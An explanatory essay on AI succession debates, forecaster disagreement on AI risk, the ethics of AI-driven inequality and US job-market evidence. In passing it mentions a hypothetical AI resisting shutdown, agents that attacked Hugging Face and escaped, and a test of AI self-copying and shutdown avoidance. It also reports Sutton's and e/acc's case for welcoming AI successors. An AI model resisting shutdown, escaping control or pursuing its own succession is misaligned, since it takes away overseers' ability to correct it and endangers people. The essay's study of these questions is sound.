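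Russell's description leaves out the public's consent. The statement would forbid even a perfectly safe superintelligence if most people didn't want one, so it also covers people who would object to living under a benevolent AI. In a poll of Americans that the institute published at the same time, 64 percent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this number by subtracting the 5 percent who like the present lack of regulation, but someone can want more regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

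### Page and Musk

Larry Page, who co-founded Google, is the most famous person said to welcome AI successors, but almost everything known about his view comes from other people. Musk testified about it under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that in 2015 Page predicted AI would bring utopia and, when Musk raised the risks, called him a "specieist", meaning a person who puts humans ahead of digital minds. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

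Musk also testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

Tegmark witnessed one of their arguments and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In his account, too, Page called Musk a speciesist. Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people set digital minds free and did not try to enslave them. Tegmark does not portray Page as indifferent to human deaths, and the remark that extinction would be fine comes from Musk alone. Tegmark is not a neutral witness, since Musk gave his institute $10 million, but he wrote the book years before the lawsuit.

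Musk had reasons to tell the story dramatically. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages on the grounds that OpenAI had betrayed a mission to protect humanity, so it helped his case to show that the mission began with a quarrel over human survival. He also testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had simply lost a power struggle. Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and for that control to pass to his children after his death (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk told the jury that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it, and later acknowledged that his own AI company is for-profit (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs.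 OpenAI*, 2026).

The word "speciesist" comes from the campaign for animal rights, where it means treating a being's suffering as less important only because of its species. If a computer program could suffer or enjoy life, it would be wrong to ignore its interests for the same reason. But human interests would still count too, so opposing speciesism can't alone justify killing eight billion humans to make room for digital minds. A person who welcomed human extinction would need a further belief, such as that the new minds would live much better lives than we do or achieve far more.

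Musk's hopes are closer to Page's than their quarrel suggests. He told the court that a superintelligent AI would be like a very smart child, in that its parents can't control it once it grows up but can teach it to be honest and good (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). People who welcome AI as humanity's successor have used the same comparison for decades.

### Machines as descendants

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time, but later the machines would seek their own fortunes while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". In *Robot* (1999), he proposed taxing fully automated companies to pay everyone a pension.

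Parents can accept that their children will outlive them because they expect to die anyway, and because children don't usually kill their parents. Moravec's comparison works best for a slow change in which everybody alive gets a full life. It doesn't fit Hinton's ten-year timescale, or a future in which AI uses the farmland for data centres. Even for a slow change, the comparison depends on machines inheriting something people value, as parents hope their children will.

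Richard Sutton gives the most careful recent defence of succession. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, a method in which AI learns by trial and error. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable for four reasons:

- No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
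- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with most of this. They too think superintelligence would take power from people, and that companies will build it unless someone stops them. They disagree with Sutton's first claim, since their treaty would need governments to act together on this one question, but a treaty doesn't require a common view of how to run the world. Countries that agreed about little else have banned chemical weapons, although some have cheated.

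Sutton would welcome succession partly because building a mind would mean people had succeeded in understanding their own, which they have tried to do for thousands of years. He also takes "the point of view of the universe", in which dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings. Until now every intelligent being has come from reproduction, which works without anyone understanding it, but designed minds could be understood and deliberately improved. He thinks we can choose to regard them as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and feel horror.

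Patel agreed with all four reasons but was not reassured. Even if AI counts as part of humanity, he said, so did the Nazis, and nobody would want to hand them the future. Sutton answered that most people already have no say over atomic bombs or governments, and that being here first should not make us feel entitled to have things our way. He is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad" and humanity's record far from perfect. These views may explain why he worries less than others about losing control, but people with little control over their government can still fear getting a worse one.

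Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, a condition that many of his opponents would accept. Human extinction caused by AI would break that rule, and so might building a superintelligence that most people reject. The 2025 statement asks for public support on much the same principle. Sutton doesn't explain how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable. He may be thinking of people who choose to improve themselves, because he counts "augmented humans" among the possible successors. In a talk at the University of Toronto, he said that people should treat some AI systems more like citizens than tools, and that it would be unethical to keep powerful ones as slaves (Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*).

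The effective accelerationists, or e/acc, turned similar ideas into an online movement in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos" and now runs a company that develops AI chips. He and his co-authors argued that the laws of physics favour forms of life that capture and use ever more energy, and that people should help this process along. They said they had no particular loyalty to biological life. But an outcome isn't desirable just because physics favours it, and people already resist physical tendencies when they dam rivers. Many investors and programmers who put "e/acc" next to their names online, including Andreessen for a time, seemed to mean only that they opposed rules on AI.

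Hinton accepts much of Sutton's forecast but rejects his verdict. He has said that humanity may be only a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Yet in October 2026 he said that he was willing to be selfish and choose humans, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He can't be choosing them merely because he believes that machines lack subjective experience, since he thinks people are much too confident of that. Better forecasts would not settle his disagreement with Sutton.

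### Why LeCun and Andreessen expect neither

Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen think that AI will remain under human control, so they don't expect it to replace humanity. In 2024 LeCun told The Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that being intelligent doesn't entail wanting to dominate. In his view, humans want status and power because they evolved as social animals, and the cleverest people are rarely in charge. Engineers would build AI without such drives, give it fixed objectives that work as guardrails, and improve those guardrails over the years, as they did to make jet engines safe.

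This is a good answer to people who imagine a machine with human ambitions, but the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on them. The shipping AI resists a shutdown because a shutdown would stop it from cutting delivery times. LeCun's guardrails are meant to prevent this, and they would work if engineers could specify them correctly and the AI could not get round them. But he plans to put them into a new kind of AI, which he left Meta in late 2025 to develop. He considers language models, the basis of today's leading systems, a dead end, and said in 2024 that they were less intelligent than a house cat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were built on language models without his guardrails, so his plan offers no reassurance about systems like these.

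In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that AI is math and code that people build, own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But the Hugging Face agents escaped without being alive. He made a better point when he asked how the theory behind the fear of AI could be tested and what would prove it wrong. If nothing could, he argued, the fear is closer to a religion than to science.

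### Twenty-two people argue for eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for such tests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were experts who worried about AI. Both groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

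All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

| Median answers | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
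| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

After eight weeks the groups' estimates had moved only slightly and were still more than a hundredfold apart. The debate accounted for only part of this movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

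The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming, but their estimates of when it would take over from humans differed by 405 years. Many sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond to danger in time. They also distrusted arguments with many steps, such as the one for loss of control. The concerned group's starting point was that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

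One of the best tests Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether independent evaluators would discover, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They calculated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. To illustrate the effect of an informative question, they describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and gives some warning sign a 20 percent chance of appearing. If it appears, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, to about 3.4 percent, but remains far below the concerned group's estimates. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, so the events of 2026 would be a reason to ask them again.

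The study was small, and its participants did not represent the public or AI researchers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for it, and its staff helped find the concerned experts. But the question about displacement is useful here because it describes succession without calling it a disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that some participants might not regard displacement as bad, so two people could both have answered 2045 and disagreed about whether they wanted it to happen.

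### What larger surveys found

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to something as bad as human extinction. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power gave a median answer of 5 percent. Others, asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. This inconsistency supports Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to make these estimates.

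Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. Some experts may therefore be sceptical because they have never considered the main argument, but this can't explain the sceptics in Rosenberg's study, who had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject.

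*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examined what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk. It traced their disagreement about extinction mainly to different beliefs about complex systems. Some guests thought engineers can design these systems to behave as intended, while others thought important behaviour emerges without anybody designing it. LeCun's jet engine example fits the first belief, and Yudkowsky and Soares's account of AI as something developers grow fits the second.

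## How one outcome receives opposite verdicts

People who agree on every fact can still judge forecasts about money differently, just as they can with forecasts of succession. The disagreement is easiest to see in an imaginary country where everyone accepts the same numbers.

Suppose a country has 90 workers and ten owners, and AI raises its annual output from 100 to 300 units, each worth $60,000. The labour share falls from 60 to 20 percent, so labour income stays at 60 units while capital income rises from 40 to 240. These figures are adjusted for price changes, so workers can buy exactly as much as before. The government can also tax capital income at 25 percent and pay the money to the workers.

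| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Owners' total income | 40 | 240 | 180 |
| Income of each worker | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Income of each owner | $240,000 | $1.44 million | $1.08 million |
| Owner's income as a multiple of a worker's | 6 | 36 | 13.5 |

### Triumph, stagnation or dispossession

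An optimist can call the result without the levy a triumph, since the country produces three times as much and nobody has lost a dollar. A worker can call it stagnation, because nine people out of ten are no better off. It is also fair to call it dispossession, because the workers' share of what the country produces has fallen from most of it to a fifth, and if machines do most of the work, the owners have much less reason to care whether the workers come to work.

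The levy raises 60 and doubles each worker's income, so the claim that workers' incomes have stagnated no longer holds. The owners keep 180, four and a half times what they had before AI. But the labour share is still 20 percent, and the same ten people own the machines. Half of every worker's income now comes from a tax that a later government could repeal, and the income gap between an owner and a worker is more than twice as wide as before AI.

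A levy of 50 percent would restore the old ratio between the two incomes. Workers would get 180 and owners 120, three times what each had before. Since nobody would have lost income, anyone who still called this dispossession would have to mean something else, such as no longer being needed or living on a payment that other people control.

Khosla and Altman both think politics would determine which of these results occurs. According to a comment on Altman's 2021 essay, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution*, the difference between a "post-scarcity utopia" and a "feudal dystopia" depends on how a society distributes wealth, power and dignity. A tax directly redistributes only the wealth.

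### Do people lose anything when others gain more?

Most people who dislike the result without the levy would say it is too unequal, which can mean two things. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished them in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). An egalitarian, in his sense, thinks it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Someone who holds what he called the priority view thinks a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, but does not object to the gap itself. Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them.

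Both would welcome the levy, since nine workers benefit more from $40,000 each than one owner does from the same $360,000. They might welcome it even if it discouraged investment. If capital income came to only 200 as a result, workers would still have 110, as long as their pay did not fall.

They may disagree about whether AI without the levy is better than no AI. Parfit compared a world where everyone is at 100 with one where half the people are at 100 and half at 200. On the priority view, the second world is better because some people gain and nobody loses. Moderate egalitarians think its inequality is bad but the gains outweigh it. Strong egalitarians think the inequality can make the second world worse overall. So a person who would rather have no AI than flat pay and soaring profits, purely because of the gap, has to be a strong egalitarian.

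Parfit raised the "levelling down objection" against egalitarians of both kinds. If inequality is bad in itself, a fire that destroyed the owners' extra machines and helped no worker would be an improvement in at least one respect. Some egalitarians accept this. Larry Temkin wrote that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though he did not want anybody blinded. His *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. Others reply that they would always judge levelling down to be worse overall. Parfit (2012) thought this did not help them, because we should reject a theory that gives implausible reasons even when its verdict is sensible.

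Parfit set aside the question of who is entitled to what. He noted that the philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the whole subject of distribution, arguing that most goods already belong to somebody and so are not available to distribute. An owner who agrees with Nozick could call the levy itself dispossession. Parfit found such claims weak when wealth arrives by luck, as when the wind blows manna into one person's lap. An heir whose shares soar because of AI is close to that case, closer than an engineer who spent ten years building the system.

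People who don't mind gaps for their own sake may still have reason to mind this one. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea of positional goods. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, defines them as scarce goods whose supply can't grow much without a loss of quality, at least for some years. Old paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs are examples. Growth cannot give these to everyone, so they tend to go to whoever ranks highest in income or qualifications.

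Suppose the imaginary country has a few houses within walking distance of its best hospital. Before AI, a worker who spent half her income on housing could pay $20,000 a year, and an owner who spent a tenth could pay $24,000. With the levy, the worker's income doubles and she can pay $40,000, but the owner can pay $108,000, so she has almost no chance of living there.

Hirsch thought competition for the best jobs would mostly be wasteful, because applicants would spend more and more years on education to reach the same jobs. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) illustrated his argument with a circus crowd, where one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone else does too. If AI left only a few paid jobs, people might compete even harder for them.

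Hirsch's critics accept that some goods will stay scarce. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, complains that Hirsch drew needlessly gloomy conclusions from this. The economic historian John Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, even sees competition for positional goods as a way to spread the benefits of growth. One reason to agree is that a buyer who pays three times as much for the same house gets no better housing, while the seller gets the money. But that helps only workers who have a house to sell. Hirsch's argument is weak for paintings, which nobody needs, and much stronger for homes near hospitals and schools.

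### Is paid work a burden or a purpose?

Fortune (2026) reported that Khosla sees no reason a child who is five today should ever need to look for a job. Some parents would hear that as a promise and others as a threat. Part of the fear is about money. Benanav's *Automation and the Future of Work* describes a common argument that automation should free people from toil but could become a nightmare, because most people must work to live. The levy, if large enough, would address that part of the fear but not Hinton's worry about dignity.

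John Maynard Keynes worried about the same thing in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought people would then be able to satisfy their absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have, but that their relative needs, which they satisfy by feeling superior to others, might be insatiable.

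Keynes expected the new freedom to be hard at first. He wrote that for people who toil, "leisure is a longed-for sweet—until they get it", and he feared a general "nervous breakdown". He saw the rich of his day as an advance guard, and thought most had failed to use their time well. He suggested sharing the remaining work during the transition, through three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. In the long run, he was hopeful that people would learn to live well without the pressure to earn.

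Incomes have grown roughly as Keynes predicted, but people in rich countries still work far more than the 15 hours a week he expected. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction about hours "far off the mark". Hirsch's argument offers one explanation, since people who want a home in a good neighbourhood have to keep earning as much as their rivals.

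In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that automating work is both possible and desirable, because work is bad for most people most of the time. In "The Case Against Work", an article in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, he argues that the labour market in most developed countries has settled into a pattern that makes work very bad for many people, and that it is getting worse. He doesn't limit his criticism to certain jobs, since an opponent could answer that people should reform those jobs or find better ones. He also doesn't claim that work is bad by its very nature, since people could conceivably change the economy that makes it bad.

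Khosla makes a similar complaint when he calls many jobs servitude. This is a good argument for getting rid of bad jobs, but it doesn't show that people would be happier with no jobs at all. Someone who fully agreed with Danaher's complaint could instead ask for shorter hours and more say at work.

AI might also make more than jobs unnecessary. Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagines a "solved world" in which superintelligence has gone well and no practical task needs human effort. He regards the loss of paid work as a fairly shallow problem, because people could develop a culture of leisure. The deeper problem, which no division of the country's 300 units would solve, is that many things we do for their own sake also depend on being useful. If a treatment keeps you fit, you have less reason to run. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* gives his example of parenting, which loses much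 of its point if an AI nanny would raise the child better.

Khosla addresses the loss of purpose in *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, where he expects people to strive for status, reputation, competition and the mastery of skills. Anyone can try to master a skill, but status depends on ranking above others, so most people cannot come first. If people pursue status instead of wages, abundance will not end the competition between them.

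Research on unemployment supports the view that work matters for more than the pay. In 1998 the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann used surveys that followed German men for several years and found that unemployment made them much less satisfied with their lives. Lost income explained far less of the drop than other causes did. But in 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they retired, even though they still had no job. Much of the harm may therefore come from failing to do what other people expect. If AI put nearly everyone out of work, that expectation could fade. But a 50-year-old who lost her job early would benefit little, because most of her friends would still be working.

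### What people did with $1,000 a month

The cash payment experiment that Altman helped fund is relevant to several of these judgments. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that 1,000 people chosen at random received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month for comparison. The participants lived in Texas or Illinois, were 21 to 40 years old and had low or modest incomes. Their households had made an average of about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by 40 percent.

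In results Vivalt and colleagues revised in January 2026, people who got the larger payment earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, excluding the payments. The share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. They worked one to two hours a week less, their partners worked less by a similar amount, and leisure took up more of the freed time than anything else. They did not get better jobs, and there was no clear increase in new businesses or degrees. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but were no happier than the comparison group in the second and third.

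People who agree on these results can still judge them in opposite ways. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that "other productive activities" did not make up for the moderate fall in work. That is a failure if free time has no value. Someone who sees work as a burden could answer that the recipients used some of the money to buy themselves an extra hour or two of free time, which is what Khosla wants for everybody. Vivalt and colleagues also count greater choice over how to spend one's time among the main benefits. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, Jesús Gerena (2024), who runs the anti-poverty group UpTogether, complained that much of the press had read the trial as confirming stereotypes about poor people.

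The fading well-being suggests that higher incomes alone may not make people lastingly happier. The evidence is not conclusive, since some studies of lottery winners have found lasting gains, as Vivalt and colleagues acknowledge. The recipients also knew that their payments would end, and they looked harder for jobs in the final year.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the UBI Paper* called the trial the best data so far on basic income, while noting many ways it differed from a real basic income. The most important difference for a world without work is that the recipients could choose how much to work. They cut their hours a little, most of their neighbours still had jobs, and they could look for more work if they regretted it. AI would take that choice away from many people, and the German studies are better evidence of how losing it feels.

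### Income that someone else can stop

In the imaginary country with the levy, each worker gets $40,000 in wages and $40,000 from the levy. If a new government halved the levy, the workers' total income would fall by a quarter, from 120 to 90, and the owners would gain 30. Like the claims handlers, the workers could do little about it by striking.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account of equality explains why this could matter even if no government ever touched the levy. According to Richard Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), she rejects the view that justice means removing the effects of undeserved bad luck, and defends "democratic equality" instead. She cares most about how people relate to one another. Equals aren't subject to somebody else's will and don't have to beg for their share. The distribution of income matters to her mainly because it can protect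 or destroy relations of equality.

Whether the levy meets Anderson's standard depends on its legal form. If every citizen receives the payment by right and no official can withhold it from someone who criticises the government, it need not make anyone subordinate. Most pensioners already live on payments like this. A payment that the owners made out of generosity and could stop would fail her standard, even at a million dollars a year.

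Wages are not very secure either, because employers can dismiss workers. Few workers can go without pay for long, so a regular payment makes it easier to turn down a bad job. In the OpenResearch trial, spells without work lasted an average of 7.8 months in the comparison group and 0.8 months longer among people who got $1,000 a month, which is consistent with their being able to afford to wait for a better job. But being able to turn down a job gives a worker power only if an employer wants to hire her. One concern, raised in a blog post published by the University of Bath, is that basic income could make life "more tolerable" while people give up purpose and the ability to mobilise.

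Workers who are no longer needed could also lose a moral argument for a share of what is produced. Parfit described theories of fairness based on mutual benefit, in which people who produce something together should share it equally and people who cannot contribute have no claim. Workers can appeal to these theories only while the country needs them. After that, they would have to argue that they deserve a share as fellow citizens, or that benefits matter more to people who are worse off. These are good arguments, but owners who believe in fair exchange may not accept them.

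If workers owned a quarter of the machines, they would get 60 in dividends and the other owners would get 180, the same incomes as with the levy. Anyone who prefers the shares must therefore care about security or standing. The preference is reasonable because a government can usually change a tax rate more easily than it can confiscate property, although a government that no longer needs its citizens could do either.

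### Can later gains make up for harm now?

Suppose the country has a difficult transition in which each worker's income drops from $40,000 to $30,000 and stays there for 20 years, until the levy starts and raises it to $80,000 for good. In total dollars, five years of gains make up for the 20 years of losses. But a worker who is 50 when the transition begins and dies at 73 loses $200,000 and gains only $120,000. Most of the benefit goes to people who were children at the time or not yet born.

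Keynes sympathized with both sides. He considered avarice a vice, but thought people had to keep treating it as useful for at least another hundred years because only avarice could lead them out of poverty. He also made fun of the "purposive" man, who always saves his jam for tomorrow. To illustrate the danger of always postponing enjoyment, he retold a scene from *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a professor owes a tailor £2,000 and offers to double the debt if he waits another year. The tailor always agrees, so the professor never pays.

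People who would accept the sacrifice can point out that later generations may be very large, and that a cure found during the difficult years would help everyone in them. But on the priority view, the losses count for more than the gains because they fall on people with $40,000, while the gains go to people with $80,000. Parfit thought this view applied whether or not the two groups knew the other existed.

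In this example the country can avoid the sacrifice. Compensating every worker for 20 years of losses would cost $18 million before interest, which equals one year's output after AI has tripled it. A government could borrow the money and repay it once the country is richer, as long as lenders believed the boom was coming. Anyone who says that later gains justify the harm should therefore explain why the people who gain can't compensate the workers.

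### How much risk is a large gain worth?

Suppose AI will either triple output or kill everyone. A person who cared only about expected output, the average result weighted by its probability, would accept any chance of extinction below two thirds, because a one-in-three chance of tripling output gives the same expected output as keeping today's level for certain. Hardly anyone would take that bet. Extra income matters less as people get richer, so it can't make up for a large risk of losing everything.

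People have more reason to accept the risks of AI if it could greatly extend their lives. Nick Bostrom became famous for warning about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Levy writes in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'* that Bostrom has since argued that a small chance of annihilation might be worth the risk, because advanced AI might free humanity from "its universal death sentence", the fact that everyone alive today will otherwise die.

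A hypothetical example shows when building superintelligence sooner would save more lives. Suppose it would prevent nearly all deaths but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would cut that chance to 5 percent. If it arrives now, an average of 7.2 billion of today's eight billion people survive. If it arrives in ten years, about 600 million people die in the meantime and an average of about 7.0 billion survive, so building it now saves slightly more lives. If it could prevent only half of the deaths in those ten years, waiting would save more.

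This calculation counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might live later, perhaps for thousands of generations. If their lives count for even a little, halving the risk justifies a ten-year delay. Two people could therefore agree on every probability but disagree about whether to hurry, because only one of them counts future people.

Consent matters too. A dying patient may choose a dangerous operation for herself, but a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk for eight billion people, including those who would refuse. That is a good reason to require strong public support first, as the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* does. It is less clear what to do if most people want to take the risk and a large minority does not.

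The table lists who would welcome each outcome and who would object. Where no one in this debate has taken a clear position, it lists a moral view instead.

| Outcome | Who calls it good | Who calls it bad | Premise that divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output triples, pay stays flat and the owners take the whole gain | People who hold the priority view, compared with having no AI | Strong egalitarians | Whether a wider gap can outweigh gains that make nobody poorer |
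| Everyone is rich, but a few people own vastly more | Mowshowitz | Patel | Whether relative standing matters once everyone has plenty |
| Machines do nearly all paid work, and everyone has a comfortable income | Khosla and Danaher | Hinton | Whether people need paid work for their dignity |
| Most people live on payments from a tax on the owners | Khosla | People who think, like Anderson, that equals must not depend on another's will, if the owners could stop the payments | Whether a comfortable income is enough without the power to defend it |
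| Today's workers lose income for decades, and later generations gain much more | People who add up gains and losses across generations | People who give priority to the worse off | Whether gains to richer people can make up for losses to poorer ones |
| Superintelligence offers much longer lives and a small chance of extinction | Bostrom, possibly | People who give great weight to future generations or to consent | Whose lives count, and who may take a risk on behalf of everyone |
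| AI replaces humans as the dominant form of intelligence | Sutton | Hinton | Whether machines count morally as our successors |

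## Evidence on jobs and pay

By December 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment, so most of the outcomes that people call utopian or catastrophic are still forecasts. The clearest warning sign comes from the United States, where young people are finding it harder to get the kind of office jobs AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Pessimists mostly cite studies of who gets hired, while optimists cite studies of people who already use AI at work.

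### The American job market in November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Unemployment still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, the lowest rate since January 2025 (Inquisitr, *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%*, 2026). Heather Long of Navy Federal, a credit union, called the report "shockingly bad", but Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because companies can't add many jobs when most people who want one already have one.

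The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall when people stop looking. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 in November and by one million over the year. About 170 million Americans work or look for work. If that million had all kept looking without success, unemployment would be about 4.6 percent, still far below the 10 to 20 percent Amodei has warned about.

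Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year and prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an average hour of work bought slightly less than before. These figures don't yet support Andreessen's prediction that AI will raise wages, but they don't refute it either, because many things besides AI affect pay and prices. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers compare workers whose jobs it can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

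### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Pessimists often cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for roughly one in six American workers (Fortune, 2026). The study follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

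Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups, or 89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start. Older workers show no comparable gap.

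The first version of the study reported a gap of 13 percent, and the current version reports 19 percent. Part of the increase comes from the researchers' switch to a simpler measure. On that measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points in about a year.

The gap comes from hiring. Young people in exposed jobs are no more likely to leave or lose them than before, but employers hire fewer young people into them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data on what people ask Claude to do to separate occupations where people mostly hand over tasks from those where they mostly work through tasks with the AI's help. Employment of young people fell in the first group but not in the second. This is their best evidence that AI plays some part, because it is hard to see why a general slowdown would affect only the first group.

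The 19 percent figure is incomplete without the study's first finding, that AI has not caused widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6 percent at these firms and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the total, so a drop in their employment would have little effect on the average.

Base pay has hardly changed with exposure to AI. Employers may find it easier to hire fewer people than to cut salaries. The records also leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

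Earnings look worse when researchers track graduates rather than jobs. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, new graduates from the most exposed college majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. These lower earnings are consistent with steady pay in the exposed jobs, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not included in figures for young programmers' salaries but is still included in a study of computer science graduates.

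For some graduates, especially in computing, the job market is as tough as in a major recession, according to Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*. But technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, which would hurt the same graduates even without AI, so comparing majors does not isolate AI's effect. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the new research on majors strengthens the case that AI is responsible but does not rule out this other explanation.

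### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should, according to a November 2026 estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown, who describe the report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), write that AI may be to blame. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but never got hired, which matches what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

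The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on a trend line. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million. If growth had slowed by about two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 for reasons other than AI, that would account for the whole gap. A shrinking workforce could cause some slowing, but it doesn't explain why office work lost jobs while other work gained them. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

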